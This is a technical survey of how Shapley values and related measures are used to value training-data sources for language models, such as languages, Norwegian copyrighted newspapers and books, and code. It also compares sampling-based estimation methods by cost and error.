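score of answer y for coalition S = log π₀(y) + the sum, over sources i in S, of [ log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y) ]

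Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, and πᵢ(y) is the probability after training on source i alone. Tamine and colleagues prove that this is exact, up to a constant for each prompt, if the model trains on one source after another and each stage reaches its optimum.

The sources can still interact, because the utility depends on which answer scores highest. For each coalition, the group took the highest-scoring of 16 ready-made answers to each prompt and graded it with a reward model, a separate model that rates answers. Suppose the base model prefers a bad answer to a good one by 1 unit of log-probability. If two sources each shift the preference by 1.5 units towards the good answer, either one is enough to change the choice, and they are substitutes. If each shifts it by 0.6, the choice changes only when both are present, and they are complements. But the formula leaves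 out any overlap in what the sources teach, so two copies of one source would shift the preference exactly twice as far as one copy.

To test the assumption, Tamine and colleagues trained models on three, six and nine sources in sequence and compared their results with the formula's predictions on 512 test examples. The predictions were never off by more than twice the seed noise. Very large interactions are therefore unlikely in the coalitions they tried, but the test could have missed an interaction as large as the noise itself, and they tried only one coalition of each size.

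For the base model Qwen2.5, ShareGPT and UltraChat stood apart from the other sources under one of the three reward models, while most of the Flan sources had values closer to zero. The researchers kept the sources at their original sizes, so a high value may partly reflect the amount of data. They did not compare the Shapley values with leave-one-out or report interactions between pairs of sources, although their estimated scores for all the coalitions would be enough to calculate both.

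### Languages in multilingual training

In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each language in a multilingual corpus as a source. The utility is the reduction in loss on text in one test language, so each source language has a separate Shapley value for each test language. For seven languages, they trained a 50-million-parameter model on each of the 127 non-empty coalitions and calculated the values exactly.

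Each language added a fixed amount of data to every coalition, so the total grew with the number of languages. All the Shapley values were positive, so on average each language improved results in every other language. If the total had been fixed, some values might well have been negative, because each added language would have displaced text in the test language. The positive values may also be partly due to the extra training.

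Cao and colleagues avoided both problems in another experiment, in which they trained small models on 100 billion tokens of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, keeping Chinese at 5% and varying only the balance between the other two. The loss on Chinese text still changed. In a similar comparison with a 684-million-parameter model, Japanese helped with Chinese much more than Spanish did, which they attribute to the vocabulary Chinese and Japanese share. Competition for tokens can't explain this, since the amount of Chinese and the total were both constant. The result is good evidence that Japanese can replace some Chinese text, at least better than Spanish can. To show that Japanese and Chinese are substitutes in the strict sense, the group would also have to vary the amount of Chinese and check that Japanese helps less when there is more Chinese.

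Cao and colleagues then used the Shapley values to predict the loss for any mixture. For test language j, their formula is

loss on j = (a term for model size and total data) × Θⱼ^(−γ), where Θⱼ = the sum, over languages i, of pᵢ × φᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of language i in the mixture, φᵢⱼ is its Shapley value for test language j (rescaled so that the most helpful language gets 1), and γ is a fitted constant. As Θ rises, the loss falls more and more slowly, so with the total amount of data fixed, the formula treats all the languages as substitutes and cannot represent complements. It still explained between 94% and 99% of the variation in loss on Chinese, Spanish and Japanese for random mixtures of the ten languages in the main study. The group had excluded mixtures in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer. The close fit suggests that strong complements are rare among these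 languages, at least when the test is predicting ordinary text.

The formula also produced a better mixture than eight other strategies. Cao and colleagues trained a 243-million-parameter model on each recommended mixture and added up the losses for the ten languages. The total for ShapleyLaw was 24.108, about 1.4% lower than the 24.440 for equal shares. Equal shares beat the other seven strategies, including four that also fitted formulas to training results. None of the eight used leave-one-out values, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging over coalitions produced the improvement.

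The group estimated the Shapley values for these ten-language experiments with In-Run Data Shapley. In the seven-language test, the method's estimates correlated at 0.94 with the exact values. That is encouraging, but the comparison includes each language's effect on itself, which is by far the largest effect and the easiest to estimate accurately. The first-order version they used also can't show which languages overlap.

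### Newspapers and books in Norwegian

The Norwegian government commissioned a study of sources much closer to the ones publishers license. In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked to be paid when their work was used to train AI, and the government wanted evidence for the negotiations. The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes how the library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and tested them on 28 language tasks.

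The main comparison was between a model trained on a base corpus of 40 billion words, which excluded the copyrighted books and newspapers, and one trained on an extended corpus of 82 billion words, which included them. Both models trained for 64,000 steps of about 2.5 million words each, or about four passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one. The extended model scored 6.73% higher on average. This difference measures the benefit of adding copyrighted text rather than making two more passes through the base corpus.

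The team also took the base model and trained it for another 10,000 steps on various parts of the copyrighted material:

| Extra training data | Average gain over the base model |
| --- | --- |
| Newspapers | 6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 6.52% |
| Original (untranslated) books and newspapers | 5.51% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Taken at face value, the results show that nonfiction and newspapers are strong substitutes. Their separate gains add up to 9.59 points, but together they brought only 6.52, an interaction term of −3.07. The choice of measure would greatly change nonfiction's share of the credit. Within the pair, its leave-one-out value is 6.52 − 6.37 = 0.15 points, or 2% of the joint gain, while its Shapley value is about 1.7 points, or 26%.

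But all these runs had the same number of steps. The combined corpus is more than twice the size of the newspaper corpus, so the model probably read less than half as much newspaper text in the combined run as in the newspaper run. This could account for some or all of the −3.07. Original books also appear to lower the gain from newspapers, from 6.37% to 5.51%, but perhaps only because the model read less newspaper text when books were added.

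The repetition was also uneven. According to the library, training went through the smallest collections, such as fiction, more than five times, but through newspapers only about twice. This difference may partly explain the negative result for fiction. The result also depends on the test, since fiction led to the most varied writing of any collection but the worst grammar and punctuation.

The 17 models consist of four main models, nine with extra training on copyrighted text, and four that the team trained to follow instructions. None of them had another 10,000 steps of training on the base corpus, so the gains in the table may include the benefit of training for longer.

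A fairer test of newspapers and nonfiction would reserve a fixed number of tokens for each and fill the space with more of the base corpus whenever one was absent. Four runs (with both, with either one and with neither) would then give the interaction term with the total and the amount of each source held constant:

v(both) − v(newspapers) − v(nonfiction) + v(neither)

The library suggests removing one collection at a time from the extended corpus and training from scratch on the rest, which would measure leave-one-out values. It estimates that comparing this approach with the original one would take about five times as much computation.

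The project also trained two models starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from random parameters. The copyrighted text made less difference to these models. Mistral 7B may have already learned some of the same things from its original training data, which would make that data and the copyrighted text substitutes, but nobody outside Mistral knows what the original data was.

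The evidence for the value of the copyrighted collection as a whole is stronger than the evidence for any particular split of that value between books and newspapers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026), a licensing agreement for Norwegian language models, already cites the project as having established the "substantial value" of such text.

### Code and ordinary text

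Code and prose seem more likely to complement each other than two collections of prose do. Petty found that more code in the training data improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with structured output, such as turning a sentence into a formal query, but could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. In the competitive design, the harm could come from having less ordinary text, so only the additive design can show whether the code itself causes it.

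Researchers have been removing whole domains from training corpora since at least *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from many existing models and found that code helped most with reasoning in ordinary language when it made up 15–25% of the data. This is fairly good evidence that code contributes something different, because if it taught the same things as prose but less efficiently, the best share for a language task would be zero. However, the pooled models also differ in many other ways, and the paper's own training experiments used models with only 460 million parameters, measured a tenth of the way through training.

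*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Billion-parameter models trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of physical common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), and higher on three tests that the paper classes as social reasoning (0.24 to 0.51). With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence of harm is much better than the evidence of benefit. The harm could again come from the text that the code replaced, though the paper's explanation is that code contains few descriptions of the physical world.

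*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares 14 base models with versions fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) on code, ordinary language or an equal mixture of the two. The code or mixed version came first on 64% of language tasks and on 86% of tasks that involved mathematics or understanding code. If all three fine-tuned versions were equally good and always beat the original model, the code or mixed version would come first about 67% of the time by chance, so the 64% is weak evidence that code helps. The 86% is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that code and prose are complements, because it counts wins for code alone together with wins for the mixture.

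### Different skills, different regions

Sources that serve different skills, like the collections of Finnish law and chess games, barely interact, so leave-one-out is good enough for them.

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of separation in OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They sorted most of the data by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 regions such as "social life, question-and-answer forum". They took up to 10,000 documents from each region and used gradients to estimate how much each document helped the model on four tests: social reasoning, science reasoning, social science knowledge, and science and technology knowledge.

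The social-reasoning test, SocialIQA, drew on very different regions from the other three tests. Across the 576 regions, its scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other tests, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The most extreme region was literature in the format of customer support, which in practice meant short texts with a lot of dialogue. It scored 16 standard deviations above the average region for social reasoning and below average for the other three tests.

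Matlin and colleagues checked these estimates with unlearning. For each topic, they made the model forget either the documents with the highest scores for a test or random documents from the same topic. Their project summary, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the results for 72 such pairs per test:

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting high-scoring documents (median) |
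| --- | --- |
| Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | 1.60 percentage points |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 |

The map is well supported for only one of the four tests, social reasoning. The two knowledge results are weak or indistinguishable from zero, and for science reasoning, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. The map also leaves out the specialised collections of code, mathematics and scientific papers, which may matter most for science.

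The regional scores are averages per document, so they don't measure a whole region's total contribution. The largest region is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a huge region with a modest average could matter far more than a tiny one with a high average. The scores also can't show whether two regions that help with the same test are substitutes or complements. That would require an experiment on pairs of topics, but Matlin and colleagues made the model forget documents from only one topic at a time.

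## Estimating Shapley values from sampled combinations of sources

Measuring how sources interact and averaging over those interactions both take many training runs. Methods for estimating Shapley values from a sample of coalitions differ in which coalitions they use and how much information they extract from each trained model.

The earlier example of two near-duplicate news archives, A and B, and a collection of scientific papers, C, is small enough to check each method by hand. A model scores 40 points with either archive or both, 20 with C alone, and 70 with C and at least one archive. The exact Shapley values are 21.7 for each archive and 26.7 for C.

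### Random orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Put the sources in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first source, another on the first two, and so on up to the full set.
3. Credit each source with the change in score when it joins.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each source's credits.

With n sources, the first order takes n training runs and each later one takes n − 1, because every order ends with the full set, which has already been trained on. The estimates are right on average for any utility function. They also add up to the full model's score, because the credits within each order add up to it.

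The credit from a single order can be far from the average over all orders. The order A, B, C gives 40 points to A, none to B and 30 to C. Over the six possible orders, A's credit is 0 three times, 40 twice and 50 once, so its average is 21.7 and its standard deviation is 21.9.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, use 64 orders and store each score, so a repeated coalition needs no new run. With ten sources, this would cut the expected number of runs from 640 to about 356. It would save very little with a thousand sources, because coalitions would rarely repeat.

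### An order and its reverse

A cheap improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. The reverse of A, B, C is C, B, A, which gives 20 points to C, 50 to B and none to A. Averaging the two gives 20, 25 and 25. The other two pairs come about as close:

| Order and its reverse | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 20 | 20 | 30 |
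| B, A, C and C, A, B | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Exact Shapley value | 21.7 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The estimate for A from an order and its reverse has a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 15.5 for two unrelated orders. If a source's contribution shrinks as the coalition grows, it gets too much credit when it arrives early and too little when it arrives late. A source that is early in one order is late in the reverse, so these errors largely cancel.

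The last member of a group to arrive gets the group's whole interaction term. In a group of two, each member is last in either an order or its reverse, so averaging the two orders gives each member half the term, which is its correct share. If a utility function had no interactions among three or more sources, one such pair of orders would give the exact Shapley values. The remaining errors in the table all come from the three-way term of −10. In the first pair, C and A each get −5 of it and B gets nothing, when each should get −3.3.

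Pairing an order with its reverse can also make the estimate worse. Suppose any two of three sources are enough for the full score and one source alone scores nothing. The middle source in the order then gets all the credit in both directions, so the reverse order adds no information.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, use a more general property of pairs. The coalitions that come up in the reverse order are the complements of those in the original, meaning that each contains exactly the sources the other lacks. Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two scores:

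v_odd(S) = ½ × [ v(S) − v(N without S) ]

Adding ten points to the scores of both C and AB, for example, would leave all three Shapley values unchanged. Most of the newer methods score a coalition together with its complement, which exactly removes any such shared amount.

### Stopping an order early

The last sources in a long order usually add very little, so Ghorbani and Zou stop training once the score is within a set tolerance of the full model's score and give the remaining sources zero credit for that order. They base the tolerance on how much a model's score varies when they resample the test set, since smaller differences are mostly noise.

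On the square-root curve used earlier for 1,000 equal sources, a tolerance of 0.01 would end each order after 577 sources. This would save about 42% of the runs and make every value about 1% too low. A tolerance of 0.03 would end each order after 263 sources, which would save 74% of the runs and make every value about 3% too low.

Ghorbani and Zou report that truncation saves a lot of computation without significant bias, but the bias can be much larger for a specialised source. Suppose the developer adds a collection of Finnish law that always raises the score by 0.005, whatever else is in the training set. With a tolerance of 0.01, about a quarter of the orders would end before the collection was added. Truncation counts the collection's contribution in those orders as zero instead of 0.005, so its estimated value would be about a quarter too low.

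They also tried a more drastic shortcut, Gradient Shapley, which trains one model in a single pass through the data in a random order and credits each item with the change in score when the model trains on it. Each order then takes one training run instead of n. In their tests on mislabelled examples and patient records, this gave similar results to truncated orders and better results than leave-one-out. However, it never trains a model from scratch on a coalition, so it estimates a somewhat different quantity, which also depends on how much the model forgets as training continues.

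### Sampling each coalition size separately

The Shapley value gives each coalition size equal weight, so in stratified sampling the developer estimates a source's average marginal contribution at each size and then averages over the sizes. C adds 20 points to the empty coalition, 30 to a coalition of one and 30 to a coalition of two, so its Shapley value is the average of these, 26.7.

C adds the same amount to every coalition of a given size, so one sample at each size gives its exact Shapley value. A adds an average of 40, 25 and 0 points to coalitions of zero, one and two sources. These differences between sizes account for about 57% of the variance in A's credit under random orders, and stratified sampling removes that share entirely. The rest comes from coalitions of one source, where A adds nothing to B but 50 points to C.

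The developer should therefore take more samples at the sizes where contributions vary most. For a fixed number of samples, the error is smallest when

number of samples at size s ∝ σₛ

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the source's marginal contributions at that size. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 for small coalitions and 1 for large ones, and both groups have equal weight. Splitting 40 samples 30 to 10 gives the same accuracy as splitting 50 equally. If large coalitions take longer to train, the developer should also divide σₛ by the square root of the cost per sample.

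The developer has to estimate σₛ from a pilot. In a related method, Liu and colleagues spend 20% of the budget on the pilot. In a test on feature attribution, any share from 10% to 40% worked about equally well, but a 5% share gave a final error 10–17% higher than the best of the larger shares did.

Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, apply a similar idea to sources, giving more of a fixed sampling budget to those whose values vary most. In their setting, owners send a fresh random sample of their records each time, so the Shapley value itself varies. They point out that when each draw of the data gets only a few random orders, the measured variance includes sampling error from the orders as well as real variation in the value. A developer who repeats a calculation with different random seeds would have the same trouble separating seed noise from sampling error.

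The main drawback of plain stratified sampling is that each marginal contribution requires training two models and applies to only one source. With 1,000 sources and 1,000 positions, that means estimating a million averages. A partial remedy is to rotate one order, from A, B, C to B, C, A and then C, A, B, so that every source takes every position once. In the example, this gives C its exact Shapley value of 26.7, but the estimates for A (30) and B (13.3) are wrong because the rotation controls only how many sources come before each source, not which ones.

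### Learning about every source from each model

A model trained on A and C can also provide information about B, which it left out. The stratified formula needs only averages of scores:

φᵢ = (1/n) × the sum, over sizes s from 0 to n − 1, of [ average score of coalitions of size s + 1 with i − average score of coalitions of size s without i ]

For C, the three differences are 20 − 0, 70 − 40 and 70 − 40, which again average 26.7. The Stratified SVARM method stores the averages used in these differences for every source, so each new score updates one average per source. The coalitions with C don't have to match those without it in their other members, so each training run can be used for every source.

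Jia and colleagues reused training runs in a different way in their 2019 paper. Their method, group testing, estimates the difference between two sources' Shapley values. It picks a coalition size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), then picks a random coalition of that size. After T coalitions,

estimate of φᵢ − φⱼ = (Z / T) × [ total score of coalitions with i but not j − total score of coalitions with j but not i ]

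where Z = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). With three sources, Z is 3 and the six coalitions of one or two sources are equally likely. If each comes up once, the estimated difference between C and A is 3/6 × (20 + 70 − 40 − 40) = 5, which is correct. The method then looks for values that fit all the estimated differences and add up to the full model's score.

In a later note, Wang and Jia simplified this by adding a dummy source with no data. The dummy's Shapley value is zero, so the difference between a real source's value and the dummy's is the real source's value. They also pointed out that group testing does not make full use of its scores, because a coalition that contains both A and C, or neither, has no effect on the estimated difference between them.

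Group testing can also be very noisy, because it multiplies whole scores, while permutation sampling uses changes in score. In the example, the six coalitions give estimates of −120, −120, 0, 0, 60 and 210 when the true difference is 5. Averaging the estimates from two coalitions gives a standard deviation of 80, compared with 23 for one random order, which also takes two new runs. Group testing was designed for much larger numbers of sources, where each order takes many more runs.

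### Fitting a regression to the scores

Weighted regression starts by assuming, usually wrongly, that each source adds a fixed number of points. Kernel SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, chooses the numbers βᵢ that minimise

the sum, over coalitions S, of w(|S|) × [ v(S) − the sum of βᵢ over S ]²

with the restriction that all the βᵢ add up to v(N). The weight for a coalition of size s is (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]. If the developer includes every coalition, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

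The regression gives the correct Shapley values even when its predictions are poor. In the three-source example, it gives 21.7, 21.7 and 26.7, although it predicts 21.7 points for A alone, which actually scores 40. The poor fit matters when the developer has only a sample of coalitions, because the estimates then depend on which coalitions were sampled. They also have a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

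Kernel SHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weights, so it concentrates on very small and very large ones. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP samples them in proportion to their leverage, a measure of how strongly a single observation can affect a regression. Liu and colleagues show that, for n sources, this amounts to picking a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 100 sources, Kernel SHAP would take 20% of its coalitions from sizes 1 and 99 and 22% from sizes 25 to 75. Leverage SHAP would take 2% and 52%.

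### Correcting a rough prediction

A regression-adjusted estimator also fits a prediction, h, but then uses the sampled scores to correct it:

estimate of φᵢ = φᵢ(h) + the average, over sampled coalitions, of wᵢ(S) × [ v(S) − h(S) ]

Here φᵢ(h) is the Shapley value calculated from the predictions, and wᵢ(S) is the coalition's weight in the Shapley formula divided by its probability of selection. A good h leaves smaller differences to average, but the estimate is right on average even if h is wrong, as long as the developer fits h on different coalitions from those used for the correction.

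Even a crude h can reduce the noise. If h assigns each of the three sources a third of the 70 points, the standard deviation per coalition of a group-testing estimate of the difference between C and A falls from 113 to 36. Regression MSR, one of the main methods of this kind, predicts with decision trees, which can represent interactions.

Liu and colleagues found that most of these methods have the same kind of error. For m sampled coalitions, the mean squared error is approximately

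variance of wᵢ(S) × [ v(S) − h(S) ] ÷ m

The function h is zero for group testing, the fitted line for weighted regression, and derived from each group's average for stratified averages. The paper's own method, EASE, chooses both h and the sampling probabilities to make this variance small. It fits h to pilot scores, samples more often at the coalition sizes where h predicts badly, and then refits h for the final estimate.

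One test of EASE used real data sources, the 50 US states. For each coalition of states, a model was trained on 500 people from each state in it. The coalition's utility was how well that model predicted whether Pennsylvania residents earned more than $50,000. EASE had the lowest error for most numbers of training runs tested, up to 200 per state. Its advantage was clearer here than in three tests on the input features of tabular models.

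The sampling probabilities may explain this. Compared with sampling every coalition size equally often, EASE moved about 46% of its sampling to different sizes for the states, but at most 7% for the three feature problems. Coalition size appears to matter much more when the players are training data sources, so a method's ranking on feature problems may not carry over to data problems. But this evidence comes from only one data problem, with small models and the same amount of data from every source.

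A more detailed h is not always better. In artificial games with 40 players, Liu and colleagues got similar results from a simple h and one that let each player's effect vary with coalition size. With 80 and 160 players and the same total budget, the more detailed h did worse because it had too many parameters to fit.

### Choosing the next coalition from the results so far

Most of these methods treat all coalitions of the same size alike. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each coalition based on the scores already collected. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried coalition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model assumes that coalitions differing by few sources have similar scores, and it learns how much each source matters to that similarity.

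ShaplEIG begins with n + 1 scored coalitions. It then calculates how much scoring each candidate coalition would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together, and picks the one with the largest reduction. The developer trains a model on that coalition, updates the Gaussian process with its score, and repeats the cycle. If a source seems to make little difference, a coalition's score without it already predicts the score with it well, so the method uses few runs to check that source.

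Picking the coalition with the most uncertain score often did worse than picking at random, since that score may barely affect the Shapley values. ShaplEIG almost always did at least as well as the established methods in 15 tests with 8 to 101 players. In three of the tests, the players were portions of training data, but each of these tests had only ten players, so the maximum of 512 evaluations covered half of all coalitions.

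In a test with 101 players and 2,048 evaluations, ShaplEIG took 18 hours to choose its coalitions. ShapleyOG reduced this to less than a minute by choosing coalitions in complementary pairs, modelling only the difference within each pair, and refitting the Gaussian process less often. Its average error across the 15 games in that comparison was about the same as ShaplEIG's.

This saving hardly matters to a developer whose training runs take days. Such a developer may care more that both methods require each result before the next choice can be made. With random orders or Leverage SHAP, a developer with enough hardware could train all the models at once.

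### Errors at equal budgets

Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six other methods on 15 feature-attribution games with 13 to 111 players. The players in these games are the inputs to a trained model, such as columns in a table or patches of an image, and a coalition's score is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The table shows the typical error after 1,024 evaluations in four of the games, as a percentage of the overall size of the true Shapley values. OddSHAP is a regression that, like ShapleyOG, models only the difference in score between a coalition and its complement.

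| Method | Forest Fires (13 players) | AdultCensus (14) | Bankruptcy (64) | Crime (101) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShapleyOG | 14% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| OddSHAP | 14% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Leverage SHAP | 13% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Random orders | 44% | 4.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Kernel SHAP | 14% | 3.2% | 32% | 18% |
| Regression MSR | 17% | 1.3% | 21% | 21% |
| SVARM (not stratified) | 14% | 7.5% | 42% | 126% |

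ShapleyOG was the most accurate method at every budget in all games with more than 60 players. Another method did better in some smaller games, and nobody yet knows which features of a game determine this. On average, ShapleyOG needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

Some methods that use each model to estimate every source's value still gave poor results. For 101 players, 1,024 evaluations cover only about ten random orders, but those orders gave better estimates than Kernel SHAP, Regression MSR or SVARM. SVARM's error of 126% was worse than guessing zero for every player. Part of Leverage SHAP's advantage over Kernel SHAP comes from pairing, because in this test only Leverage SHAP evaluated each coalition together with its complement.

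These errors are probably lower than they would be for training data, because the outputs of a finished model have no seed noise. ShapleyOG's Gaussian process treats the scores as almost exact, so noise could distort its estimates of which sources matter. The comparison left out EASE, and Liu and colleagues did not test EASE against either adaptive method.

### Comparing the methods

If a method's estimates don't add up to the full model's score, the simplest fix is to divide the difference equally among the sources. This never increases the total squared error, because the true values do add up, but it can give a small credit to a source that contributed nothing.

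| Method | Training runs for n sources | Bias | What it relies on | Adds up to v(N)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random orders | n for the first order, then n − 1 for each | None | Nothing about the utility | Yes |
| Orders with their reverses | 2n − 1 for the first pair, then 2n − 2 for each | None | Saves most if contributions rise or fall steadily with coalition size | Yes |
| Truncated orders | Fewer, depending on the tolerance | Usually too low, especially for specialised sources | Late arrivals add little | To within the tolerance |
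| Stratified sampling, one source at a time | Up to 2 per marginal contribution | None if it covers every size | A pilot, if sizes get different numbers of samples | Not in general |
| Group testing | 1 per coalition, shared by all sources | None in the estimated differences | Enough coalitions to average out large swings | Yes in the original; not in general with a dummy source |
| Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP | 1 per coalition, shared; at least about n | Small, shrinking with more runs | More accurate if sources add nearly fixed amounts | Yes |
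| Regression MSR and EASE | 1 per coalition, shared; enough to fit h | None if h is fitted on separate coalitions | More accurate if h predicts well | Only with an exact correction for the full and empty sets |
| ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG | About n or 2n to start, then 1 or 2 at a time | Depends on the Gaussian process; none once every coalition has an exact score | Similar coalitions have similar scores, with little seed noise | Yes, if it fits the full and empty sets exactly |

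## How the cost and the error grow with thousands of sources

The Shapley values of all the sources add up to the full model's score, so the average value falls as the number of sources rises. If ten sources share a score of 1, the average value is 0.1, and an error of 0.01 is a tenth of that. If 1,000 sources share it, the average is 0.001, and the same error is ten times the average. To bring the error back to a tenth of the average, the developer has to reduce it to 0.0001. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of random orders, so making it 100 times smaller would take 10,000 times as many orders if the contributions stayed equally variable. The contributions become less variable as the number of sources rises, which reduces the number of orders needed, but the number of training runs still becomes enormous.

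### One source among a growing number of others

The (log n)/n rule mentioned earlier comes from the asymptotic analysis by Tamine and colleagues, in which a coalition's score depends only on its mix of data. They keep one source fixed and add more and more others, each drawn independently from the same population. They represent each document as a list of numbers and the mix as the average of these lists.

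Adding source i to a coalition pulls this average towards source i. Let dᵢ be the number of documents in source i and d̄ the number in an average source. If the coalition already has k sources, and k is large, the score changes by about

(dᵢ / d̄) × cᵢ / k

Here cᵢ measures how usefully source i differs from the rest. It is positive if moving the mix towards source i raises the score, negative if that lowers the score, and zero if it makes no difference. Averaging over all the coalition sizes produces what Tamine and colleagues call the leading term:

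φᵢ ≈ (dᵢ / d̄) × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1)) / n

The sum of fractions grows like the natural logarithm of n, which is where the log n in (log n)/n comes from. With 1,000 sources, (log n)/n is about 0.007. The leading term for a source of average size with cᵢ = 1 is slightly higher, at 0.0075.

Tamine and colleagues prove that the average gap between the leading term and the exact Shapley value shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. They conclude that an estimate is reliable in percentage terms only if its error is small compared with (log n)/n. An error that shrinks towards zero more slowly than (log n)/n grows as a percentage of the value.

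Under this formula, the Shapley value of each of 1,000 sources is about 7.5 times its leave-one-out value, so both measures rank the sources in nearly the same order. If real training behaved this way, a developer could skip the sampling and use leave-one-out, although removing a single source would have such a small effect that seed noise might hide it.

A language model may not behave this way. Websites copy one another and newspapers print the same agency stories, so real sources are not independent. The theory also assumes a limit on the size of each source, but a single web crawl may be bigger than thousands of other sources combined. More text usually lowers a language model's loss even if the mix stays the same, whereas in this theory adding a second copy of everything changes nothing.

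The smoothness assumption, that a small change in the mix has a small and nearly proportional effect, may also fail. For example, a model might learn most of what it can from a collection of Finnish law when the collection makes up 0.1% of the training text, and learn little more at 0.2%. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover scores from complex training procedures.

The experiments used artificial data that fits the assumptions, with 50 to 3,500 sources of 1 to 50 data points each. They compared three estimates of the fixed source's value with the leading term: random orders, stratified sampling and a shortcut called DU-Shapley. All three moved closer to the leading term as the number of sources grew. The theory predicts that the percentage gap shrinks like 1/(log n) for n sources, so going from 50 sources to 3,500 only roughly halves it. The fixed source was also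 chosen to differ strongly from the rest in a direction that mattered to the score, and a source with a weaker effect would be harder to measure. All the experiments together took less than a minute because the scores came from a formula and no models had to be trained.

### The number of random orders for 1,000 sources

Suppose a source is worth 0.007 and the developer wants an error of at most 10%, or 0.0007. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, give the standard worst-case formula, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

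number of orders ≥ R² / (2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

R is the range of possible marginal contributions, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. If scores run from 0 to 1 and no source lowers the score, R is 1. To have a 95% chance that all 1,000 estimates are within ε, the developer can set δ to 0.05/1,000. The formula gives about 11 million random orders. Each order takes 999 new training runs, or about 11 billion runs in total. If a source can also lower the score by as much as 1, R doubles and the number of orders quadruples.

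Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a source's contributions, so its bound has to hold even for a source that adds 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half. Real contributions are unlikely to vary that much. In a random order of 1,000 sources, a given source has a 99% chance of arriving after the first ten, when it usually has little left to add. Suppose it adds 1 point if it arrives first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. Its Shapley value is 0.0075, and its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.04 across orders, compared with 0.5 in the worst case.

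Bernstein's inequality takes the variance, σ², into account:

number of orders ≥ [ 2σ²/ε² + 2R/(3ε) ] × ln(2/δ)

For the same accuracy, this asks for about 79,000 orders instead of 11 million. That is still 79 million training runs.

Even this is optimistic for most sources, because 0.007 is well above the average value. A thousand sources that share a score of 1 can't all be worth 0.007, since the values would add up to 7. In Tamine and colleagues' model, the leading terms average out to zero, with some sources positive and others negative. On the square-root curve used earlier for 1,000 equal sources, each is worth only 0.00097, and 10% accuracy takes several times as many orders:

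| | Source worth 0.0075 | Source worth 0.00097 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest acceptable error | 0.0007 | 0.000097 |
| Standard deviation of credit in one order | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| Orders, worst case (Hoeffding) | 11 million | 565 million |
| Orders, using the variance (Bernstein) | 79,000 | 334,000 |

The variance also affects how fast the number of runs grows. In Tamine and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the number of random orders needed grows faster than n²/(log n)². But if contributions shrink like 1/k, the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, and the number of orders needed for a given percentage accuracy grows only like n/(log n)². This falling variance also explains why random orders improved faster than predicted in their experiments. Each order still takes about n runs, so in the 1/k case, going from 1,000 to 2,000 sources would take a little over three times as many runs.

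Seed noise limits this saving because it doesn't shrink as sources are added. If a model's score varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two scores has a variance of 0.0002. This noise would nearly triple the variance of the credit for a source on the square-root curve. With enough sources, seed noise accounts for most of the error, and the number of orders needed again grows like n²/(log n)².

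### 64 orders or 7,000 coalitions

Practical studies use far fewer orders than this. Xu and colleagues use 64, but they divided the data for each kind of task into only four sources, of three training examples each, and scored coalitions with logistic regression. With 1,000 sources, 64 orders would take about 64,000 runs. On the square-root curve, the standard error of each estimate would be 0.0013, larger than the value itself. Over half of a source's value comes from orders in which it is among the first three to arrive. The 64 orders have only 192 of these early places, so at least 808 sources would never be in one.

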